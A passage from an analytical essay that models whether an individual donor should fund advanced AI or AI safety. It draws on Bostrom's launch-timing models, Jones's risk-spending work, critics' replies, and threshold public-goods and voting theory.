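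Suppose, for illustration, that the world has spent $1 trillion on advanced AI and that success is certain by the time spending reaches $100 trillion. Then ln(y/z) is about 4.6, and a $10,000 donation has about a one in 460 million chance of completing the work. If the donor counts only her own benefit, she would have to value the AI at 460 million times her savings for the donation to be worthwhile. If she counts 8 billion people equally, the AI would have to be worth about $600 to the average person.

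This apparent bargain assumes that the AI would never have arrived without her $10,000. Cotton-Barratt points out that work left undone today usually gets done later, so her money would mostly make the AI arrive sooner, which could be worth far less than the AI itself.

The curve with a ceiling also suits spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives the risk of extinction after N people each spend x as

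(1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−αNx),

where δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his main case δ0 is 1% and φ is one half, so unlimited money would bring the risk down to 0.5% and no further. A small addition reduces the risk in proportion to whatever removable risk is left. If earlier spending has already brought it down to 0.6%, a new donor is working on the last 0.1 percentage points.

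Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI, so in effect his p is 1. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations. In most of the exceptions, the risk is low and the spending is ineffective. His result is about what a whole society should spend, so a single donor would still have to work out how much her own money would reduce the risk.

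### A model in which middling chances are the easiest to move

In the search model above, the first efforts on a neglected project are the most productive. Others think that a project with almost no chance is usually a poor place to help. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a start-up plans to build trading drones but has given no serious thought to security. An investor hopes that good advice could raise its chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against it are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Success would then be five times as likely, but its chance would still be almost zero. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

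In the log-odds model, effort adds to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of to H. If one unit of effort adds a small amount α to the log-odds, p rises by about αp(1 − p). Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) applies this formula to the question of how far people can influence the chance of a very good future. The increase in p is 0.0099α at a probability of 1%, 0.25α at 50% and 0.098α at 89%. In the search model with q = 0.9, the increases at the same probabilities are 0.89ε, 0.40ε and 0.01ε. Because α and ε are in different units, these sizes can be compared only within each model. Of the three probabilities, 1% is the easiest to raise in the search model and the hardest in the log-odds model.

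The search model fits when one success is enough and the attempts are independent, as when chemists test thousands of compounds for one that works. The log-odds model suits a vote, where extra effort matters most when the sides are nearly equal. It may also suit a project that needs many things to go right together, because repairing one fault does little good while ten others remain. Forethought adds that the log-odds model requires a unit of effort to shift the log-odds by about the same amount whatever the starting probability, and that α varies enormously between problems.

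Advanced AI has features of both models. Looking for a missing idea is a search, and an outsider with a new approach might find it. Building a giant data centre requires money, chips, electricity and permits all at once, and a small donor can do little for a company that lacks three of them. The 40-year-old should therefore ask what her money would pay for before she picks a model.

In the log-odds model, the expected effect also depends on how unsure she is about p. Forethought compares two council votes, each with an even chance of passing. In the first, the members are undecided, so lobbying can help. In the second, the mayor has already decided and the others will follow, but nobody outside knows which way, so lobbying probably can't help. Forethought shows that the expected effect is α[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)], where p̄ is the average of p. If she thinks the true chance of AI is equally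 likely to be 10% or 90%, her average is 50%, but her expected effect is 0.09α instead of 0.25α. Using its own best guesses about a very good future, Forethought found that such uncertainty reduced the effect by about 60%, and remarked on how small the reductions were even when the outcome looked almost settled in advance.

The search model needs no such correction if her donation buys the same ε whatever the truth turns out to be. She can then subtract her average p from her average q.

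### Probabilities of exactly zero and exactly one

If nobody can build the AI, p1 and p0 are both zero, so every term on the left of the inequality is zero and she should keep her savings. But p0 could also be zero when the AI is feasible but nobody is working on it. In the search model, her first effort then raises the probability by about qε, the largest increase that an effort of ε can produce. In the log-odds model, a probability of zero means infinitely long odds, which no finite effort can change.

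If p0 is exactly one, she can't raise the probability further, so the shared benefit doesn't affect her decision. She should help only if R + D is greater than c.

She will rarely have grounds for either number. Giving AI a probability of exactly zero would mean being willing to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if AI arrives. An enormous V or R could still outweigh a probability that is only close to zero.

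### A case in which the decision changes with p

Suppose that q is 0.9 and her donation buys an ε of one in 100,000. She cares about other people, and values the AI at 200,000 times a year's savings if it arrives within forty years and at nothing if it comes later. The reward for helpers is worth 0.4 years' savings, the punishment for others 0.1, and the donation costs 1. Because p1 and p0 are almost equal, the expected net gain from helping is

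(0.9 − p) × 2 + 0.5p − 1.

The last column of the table uses the log-odds model, with α chosen so that αV is 3.5.

| Creation probability | From the shared benefit | From reward and punishment | Net gain, search model | Net gain, log-odds model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | 0.05 | +0.65 | −0.64 |
| 43% | 0.94 | 0.22 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.04 |

In the search model, she should give if p is below about 53% and keep her savings if p is higher. In the log-odds model, she should give only when the chance is moderate.

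If she cared only about herself, V might be 20 instead of 200,000, and the shared benefit would be worth almost nothing to her. With a reward and punishment worth a total of 0.5, she would never help. If they were worth 1.5, she would help only when p was above about 67%, so a rising probability would now give her more reason to help. Someone who cared about everyone would, with the same incentives of 1.5, help at any p up to the ceiling of 90%.

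In the search model, the net gain is linear in p, so her decision can change at most once as p rises. That change can easily fall within the range of current forecasts. If she cares about everyone and uses the figures in the table, then under the search model she should give if p is 28% and keep her savings if p is 63%. The AI Impacts questions implied these two chances for her.

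## What an earlier arrival is worth to people alive now

If the 40-year-old keeps her $10,000, somebody else will probably pay for the same work later. So even if she is certain that people will create advanced AI, her contribution could make it arrive sooner. An earlier arrival saves people who would have died waiting, but it may also leave less time to make the AI safe.

In his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom weighs these two effects. He takes a person-affecting view, leaving out people who don't exist yet, and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the chance that we live in a simulation.

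Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to heart surgery, though other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die before long without the operation. Waiting for a better surgeon can sometimes improve the odds. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure ageing and the diseases that kill most of them.

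A heart patient, however, agrees to his own operation. The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches such an AI. A critic on LessWrong similarly complained that the surgery analogy hands the patient's decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that one can work out the tradeoffs to inform a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves open whether the 40-year-old may help impose the risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

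### Launching now or never

In the simplest of the paper's models, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability r, launching gives each person (1 − r) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 if r is below about 97%.

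The general condition also allows for how good those years are. Let m be the yearly death rate before the AI (the μ of the lifetime formula) and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Let w0 and w1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

r < 1 − (w0 × m1) / (w1 × m).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if the AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33.3% if quality of life stays the same and 66.7% if it doubles. The 97% figure therefore depends on the belief that superintelligence would nearly eliminate ageing. It is also only a break-even point between two extreme options, and anyone who can wait should insist on a much lower risk.

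### How long to wait for a safer launch

Suppose safety research reduces the risk at a constant rate g, so that after t years it has fallen from r0 to r0e^(−gt). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − r0e^(−gt))/m1.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time:

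t* = (1/g) × ln[r0(m + g)/(m − m1)].

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. The table shows some of the waiting times Bostrom obtains with 40 and 1,400 expected years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
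| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where the table above has 31.4. A LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model spotted the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

With a risk of 50% today, the longest wait in the table comes from safety progress of 10% a year. The wait is shorter when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and when it improves very fast, because the safety work is soon finished.

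A simpler rule gives nearly the same answers. Life before the launch is short compared with 1,400 years, so ignore it and maximise the chance of living to see a launch that goes well, e^(−mt)(1 − r), where r is the risk at time t. A short further wait dt costs her m(1 − r)dt of that chance, because she may die before a launch that would have succeeded. It also gains her gr dt, because the launch becomes safer. She should wait while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal:

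gr = m(1 − r), so r = m/(m + g).

With m = 0.025 and g = 0.1, the stopping point is a risk of 0.025/0.125, or 20%. At that risk, another year of waiting loses 0.025 × 0.8 = 2 percentage points and gains 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50%, it reaches 20% after ln(0.5/0.2)/0.1, or about nine years.

The rule leaves out the 1,400-year figure, which has little effect on the timing. One commenter complained that the figure looked arbitrary and could as well have been a million. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. Using a million years instead would shorten the wait in the table from 9.4 years to 9.1. But a much smaller benefit would lengthen it, to about 19.5 years by the full formula if the AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60.

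Another commenter objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome, because the people who control a superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. That means V can be negative, whereas a failed launch in these models is worth zero. Suppose instead that a failure is as bad as 1,400 good years are good. The chance-weighted value of launching is then proportional to 1 − 2r, and by the same reasoning, the risk at which to stop waiting and launch is halved to 10%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait grows from nine years to sixteen.

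### Impatience and the value of extra years

So far, a year of life in the 31st century has counted as much as next year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for choosing between launching now and never launching from 97% to 44%.

People may also value additional years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Drawing on studies in health economics, he models the value of a life as proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long is then worth only about 14 times as much.

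The next table shows how these changes affect the case in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| No discounting, life after the launch no better than now | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting, life no better | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, extra years worth progressively less | 8.4 years |

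A higher discount rate lengthens the best wait before launch when the only benefit is a longer life, because distant centuries count for less. It can shorten the wait when life after the launch is also much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Larger benefits soon stop increasing the risk worth accepting. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, no benefit, however large, would justify launching today at a risk above about 34%. If the benefit is large enough, life before the launch becomes irrelevant, but a person still has to weigh the chance of dying before the launch against the chance that the launch fails.

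### Before and after the AI can be built

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities in their work.

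In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2 and at 25% a year for the following year, which cuts it by almost half in total. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. With AGI five years away, a 50% risk today and safety improving by 10% a year, the best pause is 1.3 years. With a 20% risk today, it is 3.6 months. Each of these pauses ends when one of the periods of fast progress ends, so the recommended length depends heavily on how long he assumes those periods last.

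If people could also shorten Phase 1, they would often do best to hurry through it. If AGI were ten years away, with a 50% risk today and 10% progress, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 4.1 years. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pause is essential. The following figures show a person's expected remaining years in the same ten-year scenario, without discounting or any change in quality of life.

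| | Launch as soon as AGI exists | Pause 1.3 years first |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists in ten years | 909 | 969 |
| AGI exists today | 700 | 1,002 |

Getting AGI ten years earlier adds 33 years to a person's life expectancy if a pause follows, but removes 209 years if none does, because people then launch at a 50% risk when they could have launched at 17%. Someone who helps a company reach AGI sooner is therefore relying on that company, or its government, to pause afterwards.

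Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A developer that paused for 1.3 years on its own would probably lose its lead before the pause ended. A government could impose a pause, but he lists many ways that could go wrong. Work might move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes that are exempt. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly afterwards. A short pause might also become a permanent ban. He therefore says that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

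The case for hurrying through Phase 1 also assumes that the fast period of safety progress, which in the model begins whenever AGI arrives, removes the same share of the risk even if researchers have had ten fewer years to prepare. If they need those years to learn what to look for, rushing Phase 1 would make the pause less productive.

Fixing the length of a pause in advance also wastes information, because tests during the pause may reveal how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and compares the best response to the results with the best fixed pause. In one scenario, responding to the tests lengthens the average pause by a year and a half and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause by two years but slightly raises the risk. The gain in expected utility is below 4%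 in all eight scenarios, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. There would be no gain if the people in charge meant to launch regardless of the results.

### How many people die during the wait

The 2.5% annual death rate assumes that people face the same risk of dying every year and have 40 years left on average. That would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's roughly 8 billion people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The assumed rate is too high for the near future because most people now alive will die decades from now. For a launch in the near future, it overstates the deaths that occur while waiting by a factor of about three.

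With m = 0.008, the stopping rule gives a risk of about 7% instead of 20%, and if the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 19 years instead of nine. People alive now will be older by then and dying at a higher rate, so the best date for them is somewhere between nine and 19 years away, and the models are biased towards too early a date on this point.

The death rate could also fall without superintelligence, which could justify a much longer wait. One LessWrong commenter noted that the paper has eight detailed scenarios for safety and also covers discounting and risk aversion, but treats medical life extension as a side check. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years might be sensible, because as many people would die during that wait as now die in less than ten years. In a scenario with AGI available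 today at a risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if deaths fall to the level expected after a successful launch. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it is 14.9 years.

Bostrom replied to such comments that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but that it has been slow and expensive treatments would not reach most of the world. He thinks cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, might already work, but hardly anyone signs up. He added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike during a long wait. These are reasons to expect little from the alternatives soon, but he gives no probability for a medical breakthrough, so readers can't tell how much to add to the waiting times. The 40-year-old could also give her savings to research on ageing, which might extend her life without the risk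 of an AI catastrophe.

### The old, the sick, the young and the secure

The best launch date differs from person to person because the stopping rule depends on a person's own death rate, which old age and serious illness both raise. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, someone with 10 expected years left has a death rate m of 0.1 and a stopping point of 50%, so she should want the launch now. With 40 expected years left the wait is about nine years, and with 70 it is about fourteen.

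People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. In the table of assumptions above, with the same discounting, someone who expects life after the launch to be ten times as good as her present one wants to wait 4.1 years, while someone who expects no improvement wants to wait 11.3 years. So a comfortable, healthy 25-year-old and a poor, sick 75-year-old want different launch dates even if they agree on all the facts.

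Many theories of public policy give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this would make the best launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch. He rejects the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would favor a later date. He argues that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely, which a successful launch would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

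People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who can wait, and a grandson might accept an earlier one for his grandmother's sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that a count of life-years leaves out much of what people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that wishes for children favour a later date and wishes for parents an earlier one, and that AI might explain the world better than anyone can now. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in a separate analysis that he had set aside.

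The cancelling argument works only for wishes about how long living relatives survive. If the 40-year-old also hopes her daughter will have children, no matching wish about her parents offsets that hope. Haggstrom thinks such preferences are common. He suspects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but the paper also has none showing that people would accept its tradeoffs.

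### What one hour is worth

These models can be used to value even a tiny change in the launch date. Suppose a launch happens one hour earlier and is just as safe. With m = 0.025 a year, a person has about a 2.9 in a million chance of dying in any given hour. If the launch is certain to succeed, avoiding that chance gives her 0.0000029 × 1,400 years, or about 35 hours of expected life. This gain is multiplied by the probability of success, so at a 20% risk of failure it falls to 28 hours. With the world's current death rate of 0.8%, the gain is about 11 hours before allowing for failure. The simple rule ignores the hour of ordinary life that the earlier launch replaces.

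Her donation would buy far less than an hour. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on advanced AI and progress is proportional to spending, her $10,000 pays for a hundred-millionth of a year's progress and brings the launch forward by about a third of a second. If success were certain, that would give her 11 seconds of expected life, so anyone who gives up a year's savings to speed up AI must be thinking of other people. Across 8 billion people, the same third of a second would be worth 2,800 years of life.

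### Faster or safer

That sum assumes that the earlier launch is just as safe, which is often doubtful. If safety research continues at its own pace, a launch one year earlier loses a year of safety progress. Let k be the share of that year's progress that people lose. Launching a year earlier then changes a person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about

m(1 − r) − kgr.

If the planned launch is close and carries a 10% risk, the speed-up gains 0.025 × 0.9 = 2.25 percentage points. Losing the whole year's safety progress subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 point. The net gain of 1.25 points is worth 17.5 years of expected life. The stopping rule would have allowed the launch at a risk of 20%, so at 10% it is already overdue, and speed is worth some loss of safety.

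If the planned launch carries a 35% risk, the speed-up gains 1.6 percentage points but losing the year's safety progress takes away 3.5, a net loss of about 26 years of expected life. Before the stopping point, then, a faster project helps only if it preserves most of the safety work. At a 35% risk, it must lose less than 46% of the year's progress, or less than about 15% if the death rate is 0.8%.

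A contribution can go from beneficial to harmful in the same way. At a risk of 35%, the 40-year-old's contribution, which brings AI forward by a third of a second, gains the world's population about 1,800 years of life if safety work keeps up and loses it about 2,100 years if it doesn't. The outcome depends on whether the organisation she funds keeps its safety research in step with its other work, or would launch with whatever safety research exists on the day.

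She could also pay for safety directly. At a risk of 20%, launching a year earlier with no loss of safety raises each person's chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points. A safety project that lowers the risk from 20% to 18% without changing the date achieves the same. With the lower death rate, a reduction to about 19.4% would be enough. This comparison doesn't depend on how long people would live after the launch. She can use it to decide whether her $10,000 would do more at an organisation that brings the launch forward or at one that reduces the risk, counting a year as equal to two points of risk. Money for safety also still does good if the launch turns out to be premature, provided that developers don't respond by launching sooner.

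### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom defines the risk as the expected share of people killed, and he notes that a 20% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent in these models to the certain death of a fifth of humanity. The two differ greatly for anyone who cares about later generations, because the surviving four-fifths could still have descendants, while extinction would leave nobody to have them.

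His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gave those descendants great weight. In it, he argued that if possible future people count, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of that future, so it is worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

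Delay is also dangerous because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background hazard against the risk of the launch. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If safety means the probability of a successful launch, this is the same stopping rule as before, with the yearly chance that civilisation ends replacing the yearly chance that a person dies. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the risk starts at 50% and g = 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 39 years instead of nine.

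In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. People who are already rich have little reason to risk their lives for more goods. But if the AI also lowers death rates, they should tolerate much more cumulative risk. Lower death rates also drive the results of the person-affecting models.

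A person can want a later launch without accepting the whole argument of "Astronomical Waste". The commenter who found the mistake in the table also calculated how long the launch could be delayed if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction and that risk falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves would launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of those years would move the launch to 11 years from now and lower the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

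People disagree about how much we care about future generations. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that governments plan the storage of nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that they spend far more on the comfort of their present citizens, and leave large debts to later ones. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this was very different from not caring whether humanity ends. The critic's argument is stronger, because the commenter's calculation shows that even a modest concern for the future can add a decade to the wait.

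Bostrom told his critics that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. Haggstrom calls the paper's statement of its limits a deniability clause, and fears that policymakers will read the results as advice. The choice of view could reverse the 40-year-old's decision. If the risk is 50% today and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, a launch in 2050 (the median expert's conditional date for AGI) would come well after the best date in the person-affecting model with a 2.5% death rate, but about 15 years before the best date in the example with future generations. On the person-affecting view, she has reason to fund a faster project even if it neglects some safety work. If she also counts future generations, the same donation does harm unless the project gives up almost no safety work.

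## When success depends on many contributors

The 40-year-old's $10,000 buys a third of a second only if progress is proportional to spending. Some projects produce nothing until they have enough money. A half-built bridge, for example, carries no traffic. Economists call something a discrete public good if it appears only once total contributions reach a threshold, and everyone then enjoys it, including people who gave nothing. If advanced AI is like that, her contribution makes a difference only if it completes the required total, and the chance of that depends on how much other people give.

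### When everyone knows the threshold

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses the case in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and everyone knows how many contributions the project needs. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) illustrates this case with a boss who emails his staff to ask for exactly two union representatives. All the staff want representation, but each would prefer two colleagues to do the work.

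A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only his own. Nobody volunteering is an equilibrium, because a lone volunteer would commit himself and still leave the staff unrepresented. Exactly two people volunteering is also an equilibrium, because everyone would lose the representation if either withdrew, and a third volunteer would add nothing. With one volunteer or three, at least one person would want to change his choice. The same people with the same wishes can therefore succeed or fail depending on what they expect of one another, which is why fear of punishment might lead a whole group to contribute.

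Refunding all contributions when the total falls short helps somewhat, because nobody then risks paying for a failure. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that everyone staying out can still be an equilibrium, since a single pledge achieves nothing, but a person who pledges anyway no longer loses by it. McBride notes in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (2010) that refunds suit money better than time and effort. A fund could hold the 40-year-old's savings until enough other donors had joined her, but it could not refund ten years of her work.

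Dufwenberg and Patel find that the wish to return kindness can settle who volunteers, but only if extra volunteers reduce the others' work. Otherwise, once two colleagues have volunteered, a third can't repay their kindness by joining them, because the first two would still have the same work to do.

### The chance of being pivotal

She will rarely know how many others are going to contribute. Suppose a project needs 501 contributors from a group of 1,001 people that includes her, and each of the other 1,000 contributes independently with probability s. Her contribution is pivotal if exactly 500 of them contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the general formula. If the project needs k contributors out of n people, her chance of being pivotal is

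(n−1 choose k−1) × s^(k−1) × (1 − s)^(n−k),

where the first factor is the number of ways to pick k−1 contributors from the n−1 other people.

Let b be the benefit to each person if the project succeeds. In the central formula, the difference a person makes is her chance of being pivotal. V is b if she is selfish, or 1,001b if she is an altruist who cares about everyone in the group equally.

| What she believes | Chance of being pivotal | Selfish person contributes if b is above | Altruist contributes if b is above |
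|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is 501, others contribute with probability 50% | 2.5% | 40c | 0.04c |
| Threshold is 501, others contribute with probability 45% | 0.017% | 6,000c | 6c |
| Threshold is 501, others contribute with probability 40% | 1 in 29 billion | 29 billion c | 29 million c |
| Threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,001 | 0.1% | 1,001c | c |

If each of the others has a 40% chance of contributing, about 400 will, and reaching a total of 500 is almost impossible. Even an altruist should then keep her money unless the benefit to each person is vast compared with her cost.

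### When nobody knows the threshold

In the last row, she is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly one more than the number of other contributors. The chance of that is 1 in 1,001, however many others contribute. In general, if the threshold is equally likely to be any number up to M, each unit has a 1/M chance of being pivotal as long as the total stays within M, so she no longer has to guess what other people will do.

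With a known threshold of 501, her chance would be 2.5% if the others were likely to come close and almost nothing if they were likely to fall far short. Uncertainty about the threshold makes her chance 0.1% in both cases, so it can either weaken or strengthen the reason to contribute.

Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that groups often provide too little when they don't know how much the good will cost, and always do when the uncertainty is great enough. In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004), an early version of work he published in 2006, McBride shows that when people can only contribute or stay out, more uncertainty raises contributions if the good is valuable enough compared with its cost, and lowers them if it isn't.

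His later paper gives examples with five people. The table shows the largest number who contribute in equilibrium when all five are selfish.

| Threshold | Cost is 45% of the benefit | Cost is 30% | Cost is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4, equally likely | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Any number from 1 to 5, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, the fourth contributor has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, because her contribution is decisive only when the threshold is 4. She would give up 30% of the benefit for that chance, but not 45%. A fifth contributor could never be pivotal, so the number stops at four. Widening the range to five equally likely values lowers the chance to one in five, which justifies giving up 15% of the benefit but not 30%. At 15%, it also becomes worthwhile to be the fifth contributor.

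More contributors don't always make success more likely. In the last column, the group is certain to succeed in every row, and uncertainty only raises the number of contributors from three to five. But when the threshold could be as low as 1 and the cost is 15%, uncertainty has one advantage, which is that everyone staying out is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone contributor has a 20% chance of success.

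Altruists contribute in cases where selfish people don't. If a project that benefits five people needs from 1 to 5 contributors, with each number equally likely, each contribution has a one-in-five chance of bringing all five the benefit. The group's expected gain from each contribution therefore equals one person's full benefit. If contributing means giving up 30% of that amount, all five should contribute if they care about one another as much as themselves, but none will if they are selfish, because each contributor's own expected gain is only 20%.

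The same calculation works for the 40-year-old. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to require any level of spending up to $100 trillion. M is then 10 billion, the number of $10,000 units in $100 trillion. If she is selfish, the AI has to be worth more than 10 billion times her savings to her. If she cares about all 8 billion people equally, it has to be worth more than $12,500 to the average person. If she gives each stranger 1% of the weight she gives herself, the figure is $1.25 million. Cotton-Barratt's rule gave about $600 for someone who counts everyone equally, because under that rule the required amount is much more likely to be just above present spending than near $100 trillion.

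### The argument about voting

Political scientists have long asked why people vote, since one vote almost never decides an election. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argue that voting can be worthwhile for people who care about their fellow citizens, and that its expected value hardly depends on the size of the electorate. One of them, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), explains that the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, but the total benefit of a better government rises in proportion to the population, so the two effects cancel.

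Suppose a better government would be worth $50 to each citizen. In a country of a million people, a vote with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election has an expected benefit of $50 to all citizens combined. The expected benefit is the same in a country of 100 million people if the chance is one in 100 million. A selfish voter has no such reason to vote, because she counts only her own expected benefit, which is less than a cent in either country.

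In the binomial table, however, the chance of being pivotal fell to one in 29 billion in a group of only 1,001, because she was sure that each of the others had a 40% probability of contributing. If she instead regarded every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then every total from 0 to 1,000 other contributors would be equally likely too, and the chance that exactly 500 of them contribute would be 1 in 1,001. Uncertainty about how likely others are to contribute has the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold. The argument for voting therefore works when an election could go either way, but not when everyone knows that the candidate is far behind.

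Voting is an imperfect comparison for building AI. If turnout falls, a tie becomes more likely, so those who still vote have a stronger reason to do so, but building advanced AI doesn't become easier when people stop contributing. If success is known to require 501 contributors, and the probability that each of 1,000 other people contributes falls from 50% to 45%, one more person's contribution is about 150 times less likely to be decisive, so discouragement can spread. On the other hand, the work needed to build AI doesn't grow with the number of people who would benefit, so an altruist's reason to help would be twice as strong in a world with twice as many people, if the threshold were the same.

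### What people do in experiments

McBride tested his predictions on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 sessions of 25 or 30 people. In each round, a computer sorted them at random into groups of five and gave everyone one token to keep or contribute. If a group reached the threshold, each member received three tokens in some sessions and six in others.

When the good was worth three tokens, changing the threshold from exactly 3 to any number from 1 to 5 should have cut the number of contributors from three to none, but the average fell only from 2.70 to 2.50. When the good was worth six, the number should have risen from three to four to five as the range widened, but the average went only from 3.44 to 3.48 to 3.49. In seven sessions, McBride changed the range partway through. Contributions moved in the predicted direction in four and in the opposite direction in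 three.

He also paid the students for accurate guesses about how many others would contribute, and used the guesses to calculate how likely each student thought she was to be pivotal. About 65% of choices matched the selfish rule, compared with about half if the students had tossed a coin. Students with a very low chance of being pivotal contributed a little less than half the time, and students with a very high chance about three quarters of the time. The chance affected their choices far less than the theory requires, and many contributed when the selfish choice was not to.

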